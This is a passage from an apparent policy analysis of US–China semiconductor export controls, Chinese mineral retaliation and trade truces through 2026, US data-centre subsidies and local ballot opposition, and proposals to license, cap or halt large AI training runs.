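| April 2025 | New US tariffs | Export licences for seven rare earths and their magnets | Stoppages at car factories |
| July 2025 | US lifts its H20 ban | Summons to Nvidia over the H20's security | None directly |
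| August–September 2025 | US takes 15% of H20 sales | Guidance against buying Nvidia chips | $2bn or more of H20 sales in one quarter |
| October 2025 | US rule on subsidiaries | Wider rare-earth controls, including on foreign goods | Suspended within weeks |

China's internet regulator said Micron's products had failed a security review, but never explained what was wrong with them. Micron estimated that about half of its sales to companies based in mainland China and Hong Kong were at risk. The sales at risk made up a low-double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue, or more than $3 billion a year based on 2022 revenue of about $31 billion.

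China also produces about 98% of the world's raw gallium, which is used in radio and power chips, and more than half of the world's germanium, which is used in optical fibre and infrared lenses. China at first required only a licence to export the two metals, then banned their sale to the United States on 3 December 2024, one day after BIS announced its own new controls. The US Geological Survey had just estimated that a complete ban on both metals would cut US output by $3.4 billion, or about 0.01% of GDP. A loss of that size is a minor problem for a government, but a ban is a serious one for a company that makes infrared lenses.

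Rare earths gave Beijing far more leverage. The United States imported only about $170 million of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2024, but small magnets made from them go into the motors and sensors of nearly every car. In May 2025 Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week because it had run out of magnets. Beijing was retaliating against Trump's tariffs that spring, not a chip rule, but chip policy became part of the dispute.

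The October 2025 controls targeted chips more directly. Manufacturers in any country would have needed a Chinese licence to export goods if controlled Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the goods' value, and Beijing would have reviewed applications case by case when the buyer made advanced chips. This resembled the foreign direct product rule, which the United States uses to apply its export controls to ASML. Fortune (2025) had already noted in August that China was adopting the American tactic of export controls.

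The antitrust case against Nvidia concerns its 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. China's market regulator approved the deal on condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms, but US controls later made it illegal for Nvidia to sell them its best chips. The regulator announced a preliminary finding against Nvidia in September 2025, while American and Chinese negotiators were meeting in Madrid. Chinese law allows a fine of 1% to 10% of a year's sales. If the regulator counted only Nvidia's sales in China, which were $17.1 billion in its 2025 financial year, the fine would be between $171 million and $1.7 billion.

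The guidance to Chinese buyers cost Nvidia more than that. In August 2025 the company said it might sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the next quarter if politics allowed, but it sold about $50 million. In September Chinese officials also told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

### Retaliation or industrial policy?

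China would have done some of this without any American controls. Made in China 2025, a government plan from 2015, aimed for domestic suppliers to provide 70% of core components within ten years. Looking at how China responds when the United States makes concessions helps distinguish retaliation from industrial policy.

The mineral controls look like retaliation. They cost Chinese exporters money, several followed US actions within days, and Beijing suspended the harshest of them when the United States suspended one of its own rules. But officials are very unlikely to have drafted the October 2025 scheme in the ten days after the US subsidiaries rule, most of which were a national holiday. The rule probably determined the timing of a plan that already existed.

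China's limits on Nvidia's chips look more like industrial policy than retaliation, because Beijing tightened them after Washington had relaxed its own. When the United States began licensing the H200 in January 2026, Chinese officials kept companies from buying it. In July they relented slightly. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reported that the government would let selected companies such as Alibaba buy limited numbers. Analysts saw this as a way to "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck" while Chinese chipmakers caught up. Each company had to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet its needs.

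ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200 deliveries in August. Most of each company's US allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to the Reuters investigation in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The article also reports that Beijing wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference (running finished models) and keep the H200s for training.

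The estimate of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At about $27,000 each, the price Reuters reported at the end of 2025, those chips would be worth about $16 billion. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 2026 and less than $1 billion in the quarter before. Either the estimate is too high or Nvidia has not yet counted most of those chips as revenue.

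Chinese companies want more Nvidia chips than Beijing lets in. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of Nvidia's weaker RTX Pro 5500 cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion. If Beijing mainly wanted to punish Nvidia, it would have targeted an order like that first. It seems to want enough Nvidia chips to keep its AI companies competitive, but not so many that they stop buying from Huawei.

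The distinction matters to chipmakers because they can lobby Washington to end a trade dispute, but no American concession will persuade Beijing to abandon its own chip industry. Nvidia spent months winning Washington's permission to sell the H200 in China, then found that it also needed Beijing's.

### Which companies can afford to support controls?

In October 2025 China punished TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to see who made them and whose work helps officials enforce US controls. TechInsights had reported that Huawei's AI processors contained parts from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix. Within days China put the firm on its unreliable entity list, which forbids Chinese companies to do business with the firm or give it information.

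The H20 summons put similar pressure on Nvidia. The Chinese regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, so Nvidia would have seemed to confirm Beijing's suspicions if it had endorsed the Chip Security Act that summer. Nvidia publicly promised "no backdoors" within a week. It might well have opposed the bill anyway, but the summons made a quiet compromise with Congress much riskier for its Chinese sales.

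Nobody can measure how many companies keep quiet for fear of Chinese retaliation, since a company that is afraid of Beijing won't want to say so. Most chipmakers also have a commercial reason to oppose controls, with or without retaliation. Fear probably matters most to companies with mixed interests, such as Lam and Applied Materials, which would like tighter limits on ASML but still sell heavily to China. Beijing could cut some of those sales if the two companies campaigned openly for tighter limits.

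Beijing's threats also lose force once it has carried them out. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Micron would stop supplying chips for servers in Chinese data centres, where its business had not recovered from the ban. Micron therefore has less to lose than it did in 2023, and it would gain if the MATCH Act held back its Chinese competitors. Anthropic, the most vocal corporate supporter of controls, stopped serving Chinese-owned companies in 2025. Nvidia has also lost nearly all of its Chinese market, but Jensen Huang hopes to win it back, so Beijing can still influence the company by offering access.

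### Trading controls for minerals

The White House first traded technology controls for minerals in the summer of 2025. Rare earths were arriving more slowly than China had promised at talks in Geneva in May, so the United States suspended some sales of jet-engine parts and semiconductor technology (Fortune, 2025). The suspension covered chip-design software. Negotiators met again in London, and in early July the United States lifted the software restrictions as shipments of rare-earth magnets resumed.

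The H20 chip was the next to become part of the trade negotiations. "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," Howard Lutnick told Reuters, according to Malay Mail (2025). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the talks, called the H20 ban "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London". Export Compliance Daily (2025) noted that a month earlier, Bessent had told Congress that the rare-earth agreement was not a "quid pro quo" and had cited the H20 ban as proof that the administration was getting tougher. Whether the administration had planned the trade from the start or Bessent was presenting a concession as a strategy, China learned that chip controls were negotiable.

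That autumn's truce was larger. It began with the Affiliates Rule, which BIS put into force on 29 September 2025. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods. Previously, the restrictions did not cover a listed company's subsidiaries unless BIS had listed them too. A listed company could therefore keep buying through a new subsidiary. The new rule extended the restrictions to any company in which listed companies together owned at least half. For example, a business was restricted if one listed company owned 30% of it and another owned 25%.

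The rule made little difference to Nvidia's best chips, because those need a licence for any buyer in China. It mattered more for chipmaking tools and parts that need a licence only when the buyer is listed. It also reached companies outside China, such as Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple car chips owned by a Chinese group that BIS had listed in 2024. The Dutch government took powers over Nexperia the day after the rule began. China then blocked exports from the company's Chinese plant, and carmakers in several countries ran short of parts.

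China announced its wider rare-earth controls on 9 October, and Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff the next day. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) set out the terms of their deal. China would suspend the October controls, issue general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users, let Nexperia's exports resume, buy soybeans, and end its investigations of American chip companies. The United States would lower tariffs and suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year. Squire Patton Boggs (2025), a law firm, described the rule's suspension as one side of an exchange.

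Bessent announced the suspension on television, and ArentFox Schiff (2025), another law firm, was struck that the news had not come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which wrote the rule. BIS's formal notice followed eleven days later. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) estimated that exporters would file 245 fewer licence applications because of the pause. That figure understates the rule's effect, because exporters would also have had to check who owned each customer, and many would have stopped selling to doubtful ones without applying for a licence.

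Each side suspended its newest export rule, but China gave up less in practice. Its April 2025 licensing system stayed in place, and a year later rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), another Reuters report. A country that delivers minerals slowly can ask for something in return each time it speeds up, and Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat quoted in the report, said Chinese officials had learned not to fulfil a promise all at once.

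The companies also benefited from the truce. They could not have ended the Chinese investigations by lobbying in Washington alone, but a president who wanted a deal could ask China to end them on the companies' behalf. This gives chipmakers another reason to support trade talks and to dislike any control that might disrupt those talks.

### The truce in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026: in May, in September, when they extended the truce, and on 19 November in Shenzhen. Both governments made the extension official on 9 November (Fitzgerald, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the subsidiaries rule on hold until 10 January 2027, after which the rule returns unless BIS acts again. China paused its October rare-earth controls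 for the same two months, along with its export bans on 16 American organisations (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026).

Neither government stopped imposing restrictions on the other. In August China tightened export controls on drones and their parts, opened a security review of imported printers and copiers, and put six American organisations on a countermeasures list. China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026) presented these measures as a response to US restrictions on Chinese companies. None of them covered rare earths, which suggests that Beijing wanted to retaliate without ending the truce.

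The truce may also have delayed an American control, if Lutnick did hold back over Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up", as Trump suggested on 16 November. "We're having a very good relationship with China right now," Trump added, according to Newsday. In that case, China obtained a delay without threatening anything. But Trump was guessing at Lutnick's motives, and his explanation is more flattering than the main alternative, that Lutnick listened to Nvidia. Senator John Kennedy wants Lutnick and Bessent to testify side by side, according to China Money Network (2026), and their testimony would be a good way to test both explanations.

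That same day BIS released its rule on remote access to chips abroad. The rule created a new problem for companies such as ByteDance. Beijing had told them to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland, and now Washington wanted a licence for large foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies.

China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry promised countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Two days later, Xi greeted Trump with a hug at Shenzhen airport. According to the official account of their meeting in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asked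 both sides to "address each other's concerns" on trade. Reuters noted that this account left out chip controls, rare earths and Nvidia. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the disputes over AI chips remained open.

On 24 November, a week after its threat, the commerce ministry extended another pause, this one in its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The ban will stay suspended until 27 January 2027, although China still forbids sales to the American military, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

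### Can the United States still tighten controls?

Since mid-2025, Washington has dropped the H20 ban and the limits on chip-design software, and suspended the Affiliates Rule. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that the administration had also decided against major new export controls on China to protect the truce. One could conclude from this record that Chinese retaliation had made chip controls unsustainable.

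The November 2026 rule is strong evidence against that conclusion. It took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. It limits remote access and, Morrison Foerster explains, also gives chip factories and packaging plants fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer is not advanced. That makes it harder for Chinese designers to have AI chips made abroad. Treasury, whose secretary had announced the suspension of the Affiliates Rule a year earlier, helped write the new rule. The officials who bargain with China evidently thought the truce could survive it.

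So far it has, but the test is only three weeks old. China may have extended its pauses on mineral export controls because it had promised to in September, and it can let them lapse in January without appearing to break that promise. Trump could also easily trade away the American rule. The truce expires on 10 January, and existing data centres have until 17 February to get a licence for their Chinese customers, so he could offer to soften the rule before many of them have had to comply. Without the scandal that led to the rule, the administration might have kept to its policy of avoiding new controls.

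The older controls have lasted much better. The United States has restricted Nvidia's newest chips since 2022, through every Chinese measure in the table, and the Netherlands has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China. The rules that Beijing has negotiated to remove were mostly a few weeks or months old, and companies and officials had not yet got used to them. Retaliation therefore seems to delay new controls and make them easier to reverse, while the main limits on China's access to compute stay in place. The H200 is the exception, since Washington had restricted it from the start but Trump agreed to license it after meeting Xi in Busan.

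Retaliation has less effect on Congress, whose members get no credit for a trade deal and can't easily repeal a law to get one. This may be partly why the White House resisted the chip bills. A president can offer Xi to lift a control that BIS wrote, but the OVERWATCH Act would forbid sales of Blackwell chips for at least 18 months whatever China offered in return. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. If Congress passes the defence bill with the chip measures by then, Trump will have less to offer Xi.

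## Why did US policy turn towards building more compute, and who resists?

Export controls divide the industry, but nearly every company in it wants more data centres. The Trump administration has offered them faster permits, federal land and help with foreign sales, and most states exempt data centres from sales tax. These measures suit a president who bargains with Beijing, because Xi has no say over data centre permits in the US. But local voters can resist the projects. In November 2026, voters in Ohio and other states decided 41 local questions about data centres, and the industry lost 40.

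### What the companies asked for

Federal help for very large AI data centres began under Biden. In his last week in office he ordered the Defense and Energy departments to lease land for them. Tenants would have had to bring clean power, meet labour standards, buy some American-made chips and follow security rules.

Trump's White House asked the public for advice on an AI Action Plan and got more than 10,000 responses. In submissions from March 2025, Anthropic called for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, about the output of 50 large nuclear reactors, OpenAI proposed special zones with quick permits, and Google asked for easier permits and more transmission lines.

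| Measure | What it does | Who asked |
|---|---|---|
| Faster permits | Shortens or avoids federal environmental reviews | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, in their submissions |
| Federal land | Opens government sites to data centres | Anthropic, in a July 2025 report |
| Export programme | Helps companies sell complete AI systems abroad | OpenAI, which wanted export policy to promote American AI |
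| Gulf chip deals | Allow a set number of chips per country | Companies with projects there, such as Nvidia and OpenAI |
| State tax exemptions | Remove sales tax on servers and other equipment | Cloud providers, in state capitals |

The White House released the plan on 23 July 2025. Jones Day's *White House Releases Plan to Build U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2025) lists its three pillars as faster innovation, more infrastructure, and diplomacy and security abroad. Trump signed three executive orders alongside the plan. One concerned "woke AI", and the other two, on data-centre permits and AI exports, gave the companies much of what they wanted (Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025)).

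The permits order covers projects that add more than 100 megawatts of demand or cost at least $500 million. It directed agencies to look for ways to avoid lengthy environmental reviews and to offer suitable federal sites. The Energy Department named four sites the next day, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the Idaho National Laboratory. The order also revoked Biden's order, which removed his conditions but kept federal land on offer.

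The submissions only partly explain the policy. Trump had declared a national energy emergency on his first day back in office, weeks before the companies wrote to him, and he needed little persuading to build. The order also helped the companies less than its title suggested, because most data centres are built on private land, where the permission that matters comes from a county board or a town council.

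That October, OpenAI also asked the White House to extend the 35% tax credit for chip factories to data centres, servers and grid equipment. Days later its finance chief suggested that the government might guarantee the industry's borrowing, then withdrew the idea. The White House's David Sacks ruled out any federal bailout for AI.

### Selling American AI abroad

The export order created a programme for "full-stack" packages, which combine hardware, data, models, security and applications. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* allowed groups of companies to apply from April 2026 to have US officials present their packages to foreign governments. They had submitted 78 applications by the end of June, according to the agency's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

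On 16 November the Commerce Department chose the first 33 consortia for the scheme, which it had by then renamed the American SI Exports Program. (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the department's new term for AI.) *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI* (Hindustan Times, 2026) had reported that Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic were also likely to be included. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes the benefits as high-level introductions, quicker export-licence reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. Since 30 November companies have also been able to apply for help with a single deal, without offering the whole stack.

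The department named the 33 groups on the same day it released its rule on remote access, which added licence requirements for five countries. A quicker review is worth more when more sales need a licence, so a company with quicker review may dislike the new rule and still gain an advantage over rivals that wait in the ordinary queue.

Some of these sales might have happened anyway. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urged the administration to use the programme as economic statecraft and not just approve deals that companies would pursue regardless. Their worry is reasonable, since Salesforce, one of the 33, already supports government work in more than 30 countries. The programme could still make a difference in a country choosing between American and Chinese suppliers, especially if federal finance makes the American offer cheaper.

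The chip deals with Gulf governments are larger and more direct. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced a campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power. That November, Commerce authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to receive the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. A year later, it agreed to let Qatar have up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

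Two-thirds of Qatar's chips are for data centres that American companies operate. The other 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company. That is twice the default quota in Biden's Diffusion Rule. BIS set the quota in H100s, so QAI's share is more than twice the quota if its chips are newer than that.

### Tax breaks in the states

About three dozen states exempt data centres from sales tax on their equipment. Servers wear out or go out of date within a few years, so an exemption keeps saving the owner money on replacements long after the building is finished. Texas requires an investment of $200 million and 20 jobs, or $10 million per required job. The subsidy tracker Good Jobs First puts the projected cost of the Texas exemption at nearly $3.3 billion (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). Virginia's legislative auditors found in 2024 that the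 state had got back 48 cents in revenue for each dollar its exemption cost.

The exemptions are hard to remove because a state that drops its own may lose projects to a neighbour. Georgia's legislature voted in 2024 to suspend its exemption for two years, and Ohio's voted in 2025 to end that state's exemption. Republican governors vetoed both measures, Brian Kemp in Georgia and Mike DeWine in Ohio.

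### What holds the builders together

Chipmakers, cloud providers and developers disagree about who should get chips, but they all benefit from a new data centre in Texas. Utilities support such projects because regulators let them earn a return on the power lines and plants they build. Gas producers and nuclear operators gain a customer that uses energy day and night. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent Constellation $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose electricity Microsoft has agreed to buy for 20 years.

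Construction unions want the work, and they give the coalition support among Democrats that Nvidia could not win alone. A large site may employ thousands of electricians, pipefitters and other tradespeople for two or three years, but far fewer people afterwards. The unions therefore depend on a steady supply of new projects, and a moratorium would hurt them sooner than Microsoft, which could keep using its existing data centres. Governors of both parties also like to announce large investments. In 2025 Josh Shapiro, Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, celebrated Amazon's $20 billion investment plan.

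These groups are paid when a site is built, regardless of which AI company succeeds or how good its product is. Their interests differ much more over who should pay for the grid. A utility is willing to spread the cost of a power line over all its customers, but a governor has to answer to those customers at the next election.

### How much does the boom add to the economy?

In 2025 politicians heard that the economy was growing only because of data centres. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, calculated that without data centres and related technology, the US economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1% in the first half of that year (Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). He added that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have grown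 more.

The figure also counted investment without subtracting the imports that went into it. GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports:

$$Y = C + I + G + X - M$$

If a company spends $100 on a server from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100, and GDP does not change because imports are subtracted. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) found that AI investment gave demand an outsized boost in the first three quarters of 2025, but that its contribution to growth was smaller once they subtracted imported hardware.

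In "The AI Boom's Two Engines", from November 2026, Furman estimates that building data centres has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the stock-market boom. In an economy of roughly $32 trillion, 0.3% is a little under $100 billion. Losing that would hurt construction firms and the states with the most sites, but a pause in building would not by itself cause a deep recession. A crash in AI shares could do more damage, and a pause might well set one off. The estimate does not cover AI's eventual effect on productivity, and Furman thinks the productivity gains so far are "debatable and not large".

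### Electricity bills

Opponents talk about noise, water, farmland and pollution, but their most effective argument has been about electricity. PJM, which runs the grid for some 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois, holds auctions to make sure it will have enough power plants. The price for the year from June 2025 was more than nine times the previous year's. The grid's independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of that year's cost to data centres, including ones nobody had built yet. Spread evenly over the population:

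$$\frac{\$9.3\ \text{billion}}{67\ \text{million people}} \approx \$139\ \text{per person}$$

Households pay only part of this directly, since shops and factories also use electricity.

Elsewhere, the evidence is more favorable to the industry. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group found that between 2019 and 2024, electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew fastest. New customers help pay for the existing grid, but they raise everyone's bills when the grid has no spare capacity and the utility must build more to serve them. Parts of PJM have reached that point.

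The companies responded to the anger. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay rates that covered the full cost of its power and to stop asking for local property-tax breaks. In March it joined Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI at the White House to sign a pledge to pay for the electricity their data centres need. The pledge did not set binding electricity rates, and it evidently did not satisfy many voters.

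### Local opposition

Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, counted $64 billion of projects that local opponents had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in the following three months. These totals overstate how much compute was lost, because most of the projects in the first total, by value, were only delayed, and developers can often move. When Tucson's council unanimously refused in August 2025 to annex the land for Project Blue, a $3.6 billion scheme linked to Amazon, the developer carried on outside the city limits. But Google withdrew a plan in Indianapolis that September just before a council vote, and Microsoft dropped one in Caledonia, Wisconsin, two weeks later.

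Olson's theory would have predicted little resistance from ratepayers, since each loses only a few dollars a month. By contrast, the few hundred people living next to a proposed site know one another, and each may lose sleep, a view or part of the value of a house. They also need only a majority on a town council. In October 2025 Kyrsten Sinema, a former senator lobbying for a data centre in Chandler, Arizona, warned the city's planners that federal preemption was coming, but the council rejected the project 7–0.

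Some campaigns are older than the AI boom. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, connects the November votes to anger over bills and pollution and to years of work by Black environmental organisers. In Memphis, the NAACP and the Southern Environmental Law Center threatened to sue xAI over gas turbines it was running without air permits near Black neighbourhoods. The campaign led the county to issue a permit for 15 turbines but did not close the plant.

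On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to Trapnell (2026), *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, though Ruddock counts 13 states. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Five communities there, including Granville and Piqua, approved outright bans, and four others banned sites that use more than 25 megawatts. All seven measures in Illinois went against the industry. A community in Wisconsin will now hold a vote on any development costing over $450 million. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where Applied Digital already has a large project and voters rejected extra reviews for industrial developments.

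Forty out of 41 is a lopsided result, but the places were not a random sample, since many held a vote because residents had organised to get one. That does less to explain the wide margins. In several Ohio towns, more than 70% of voters backed the restrictions, according to Ruddock, and a Bowling Green State University poll in October found that 71% of people across Ohio favoured a temporary ban on new construction. Ohio has more than 200 data centres, and its residents may be unusually tired of them. In a national survey by the news site Heatmap in September 2025, 44% of Americans said they would welcome a data centre nearby and 42% said they would oppose it.

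The towns' bans restrict compute less than they seem to. An H100, with its share of the server and cooling, draws about 1.4 kilowatts:

$$\frac{25\ \text{MW}}{1.4\ \text{kW}} \approx 18{,}000\ \text{chips}$$

That many chips, running at 40% of their rated speed, perform $10^{26}$ FLOP in a little over five months. A site small enough for Sunbury, Ohio, could therefore train a model that crosses California's threshold. The voters were limiting power demand, and newer chips do more computing per megawatt.

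### From town councils to governors

State governments can do much more to slow construction. Ruddock reports that Keisha Lance Bottoms, Georgia's governor-elect, and Hannah Pingree, Maine's, have called for a pause. Before winning the election to succeed Greg Abbott as governor of Texas, Gina Hinojosa urged him to impose a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. It isn't clear that a governor could do this alone, and a legislature would hear from unions and landowners with projects under way. James Talarico, Texas's US senator-elect, wants to end the state's sales-tax exemption, but that decision is up to the state government, not the US Senate.

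Georgia's utility commission may matter as much as its governor. Democrats won two of the commission's five seats in 2025 and a third in November, which gives them control. The commission sets electricity rates and decides which power plants the main utility may build, so it can refuse to make households pay for data centres without banning them.

Democrats were the most vocal about data centres in the campaign, but Republicans have joined them. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, proposed in December 2025 to protect residents from higher bills and let local governments refuse data centres. Conserve Ohio, which helped ten cities and villages with their charter amendments, is bipartisan. In Congress, the new majority may first investigate the companies' conduct. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, predicted that tech executives would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas",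 according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Do the conditions on support hold?

Subsidies create interest groups that will fight limits on computing power. A county that relies on data-centre taxes will lobby for the companies that pay them, and so will a lender with money in half-built sites. Even so, Loudoun County in Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world and gets over a third of its revenue from them, ended automatic approval for new ones in March 2025.

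Government support can also subject compute to rules that companies would resist in a bill. Applicants to the export programme had to show how they would handle export controls, end use and cybersecurity, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls for Proposals for American AI Exports Program*. The Qatar deal sets requirements for physical access, remote access and customer checks, which BIS has promised to monitor. American cloud providers avoided a general duty to check their customers in 2024, but they will have to accept such a duty in Doha to get the chips.

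Such conditions have the best record when the government could withhold something until the other side acted. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, American officials pressed the Emirati company to remove Huawei equipment and sell its Chinese investments, and G42 said it had done so. In 2025 Washington delayed chips for the Emirates until the country had firm plans to invest matching sums in the United States. The administration enforced this investment condition more visibly than any security condition.

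Promises about later conduct are harder to judge. BIS has not published the results of any audit of the chips that went to G42 and Humain. Under the November rule, the bureau can impose import restrictions or new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion, or lower their status in the export-control system. It is uncertain whether a president would use any of these measures against a government such as Qatar's, which promised $1.2 trillion in economic deals in May 2025.

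The Trump administration has changed the conditions on domestic chip subsidies. The CHIPS Act, Biden's 2022 law to subsidise chip factories, limited how far recipients could expand in China and paid them as they met construction targets. When the Trump administration turned Intel's grants into a stake of about 10% in August 2025, it released the company from most of those targets but kept limits on expansion in certain countries. In July 2026 the Commerce Department offered seven more companies $874 million, again in return for shares (Nazzaro (2026), in *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies*). A government that owns part of a chip company has a financial reason to dislike rules that reduce the company's sales.

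The federal government has also used funding conditions to discourage states from regulating AI. Under the Action Plan, agencies are to consider a state's AI laws when they award AI-related money. In December 2025, Trump issued an order threatening to withhold some broadband funds from states whose AI laws the administration found too burdensome. New York still went ahead with the RAISE Act.

In July 2025 Ohio's utility regulator imposed the condition with the clearest effect. It required new data centres above 25 megawatts in the territory of AEP Ohio, a large utility, to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less. The utility enforces this through its monthly bills, so no inspector is needed. Requests for power in the territory fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13 within months. Most of the requests that disappeared were probably speculative, since a developer that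 means to build can afford to pay for power it will use.

No comparable policy covers what happens inside the data centers. Trump's order on permits does not require developers to report the size of their clusters or the identity of their customers. BIS had proposed both requirements in 2024, and any project above 100 megawatts would be large enough to interest the agency. The government could most easily add such a requirement at the four Energy Department sites, because it owns the land and could write the requirement into any lease it has not yet signed.

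## Could licences, caps or a pause on large-scale compute become politically possible?

No American law stops a company from starting a training run of any size. Yet in December, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all called for strict limits on the same day. A federal power to stop a dangerous model now has sponsors in both parties, but a cap on training compute and an international halt have very few supporters among those who would have to enact them.

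### Four regimes

A licence could cover a large training run or only the release of the finished model. The closest proposal to a licence is a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, which Biometric Update describes in *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill would forbid developers from releasing a model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations until they had put it through a federal testing programme. Because it covers only release, a company could still train the model and use it internally.

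Under a blocking power, a company can go ahead unless officials step in. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main AI safety bill before Congress, would give the commerce secretary this power over models above $10^{26}$ operations. It is hard to say whether this is stricter than a licence, because a licensing office that approves everything delays a developer by a few weeks, while one blocking order could stop a company's best model for months.

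A cap, unlike a licence, makes no exception for a careful developer. In 2025 Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, proposed a limit of $10^{27}$ FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in training. If the largest training runs have kept growing fourfold a year, they passed Aguirre's limit around the start of 2026. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would instead cap the compute that companies use for AI research, leaving the rest of their chips free to serve customers.

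An international halt sets a much lower cap and applies it in many countries at once. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence since the 2000s, published a draft treaty in November 2025. It would ban training above $10^{24}$ FLOP, monitor training above $10^{22}$, and bring every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s under supervision. At 40% of their rated speed, 16 H100s would reach the ban after

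$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times (4 \times 10^{14})} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{8}\ \text{seconds} \approx 5\ \text{years}$$

so a cluster small enough to escape supervision could hardly break the rule. DeepSeek's V3 took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and the treaty would forbid anyone to train another like it.

| | Chipmakers | Cloud providers | Frontier developers | Smaller developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
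| Licence | Little, unless refusals are common | Tenants wait before using new models | Delay and disclosure for each model | Nothing, until they reach the threshold |
| Blocking power | Little | A tenant's business during an order | Possible loss of their best model for months | The same, if they cross the threshold |
| Cap at $10^{27}$ | Largest training orders | Largest training contracts | Cannot use their advantage in compute | Nothing soon; they can catch up |
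| Halt at $10^{24}$ | Most growth in AI sales | Inspections, and far less new demand | Can sell existing models but not build better ones | Most new general-purpose models |

The cost of a blocking order is the easiest to estimate. At $2 an hour each, 100,000 H100s cost $4.8 million a day. An order under the FRONTIER Act could last 135 days before the secretary had to renew it, and leaving every chip idle for that long would cost about $650 million. A developer could still use the chips to serve customers, so it would lose less than that on them, but it might lose far more in sales to a competitor.

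### From a licence to a slowdown

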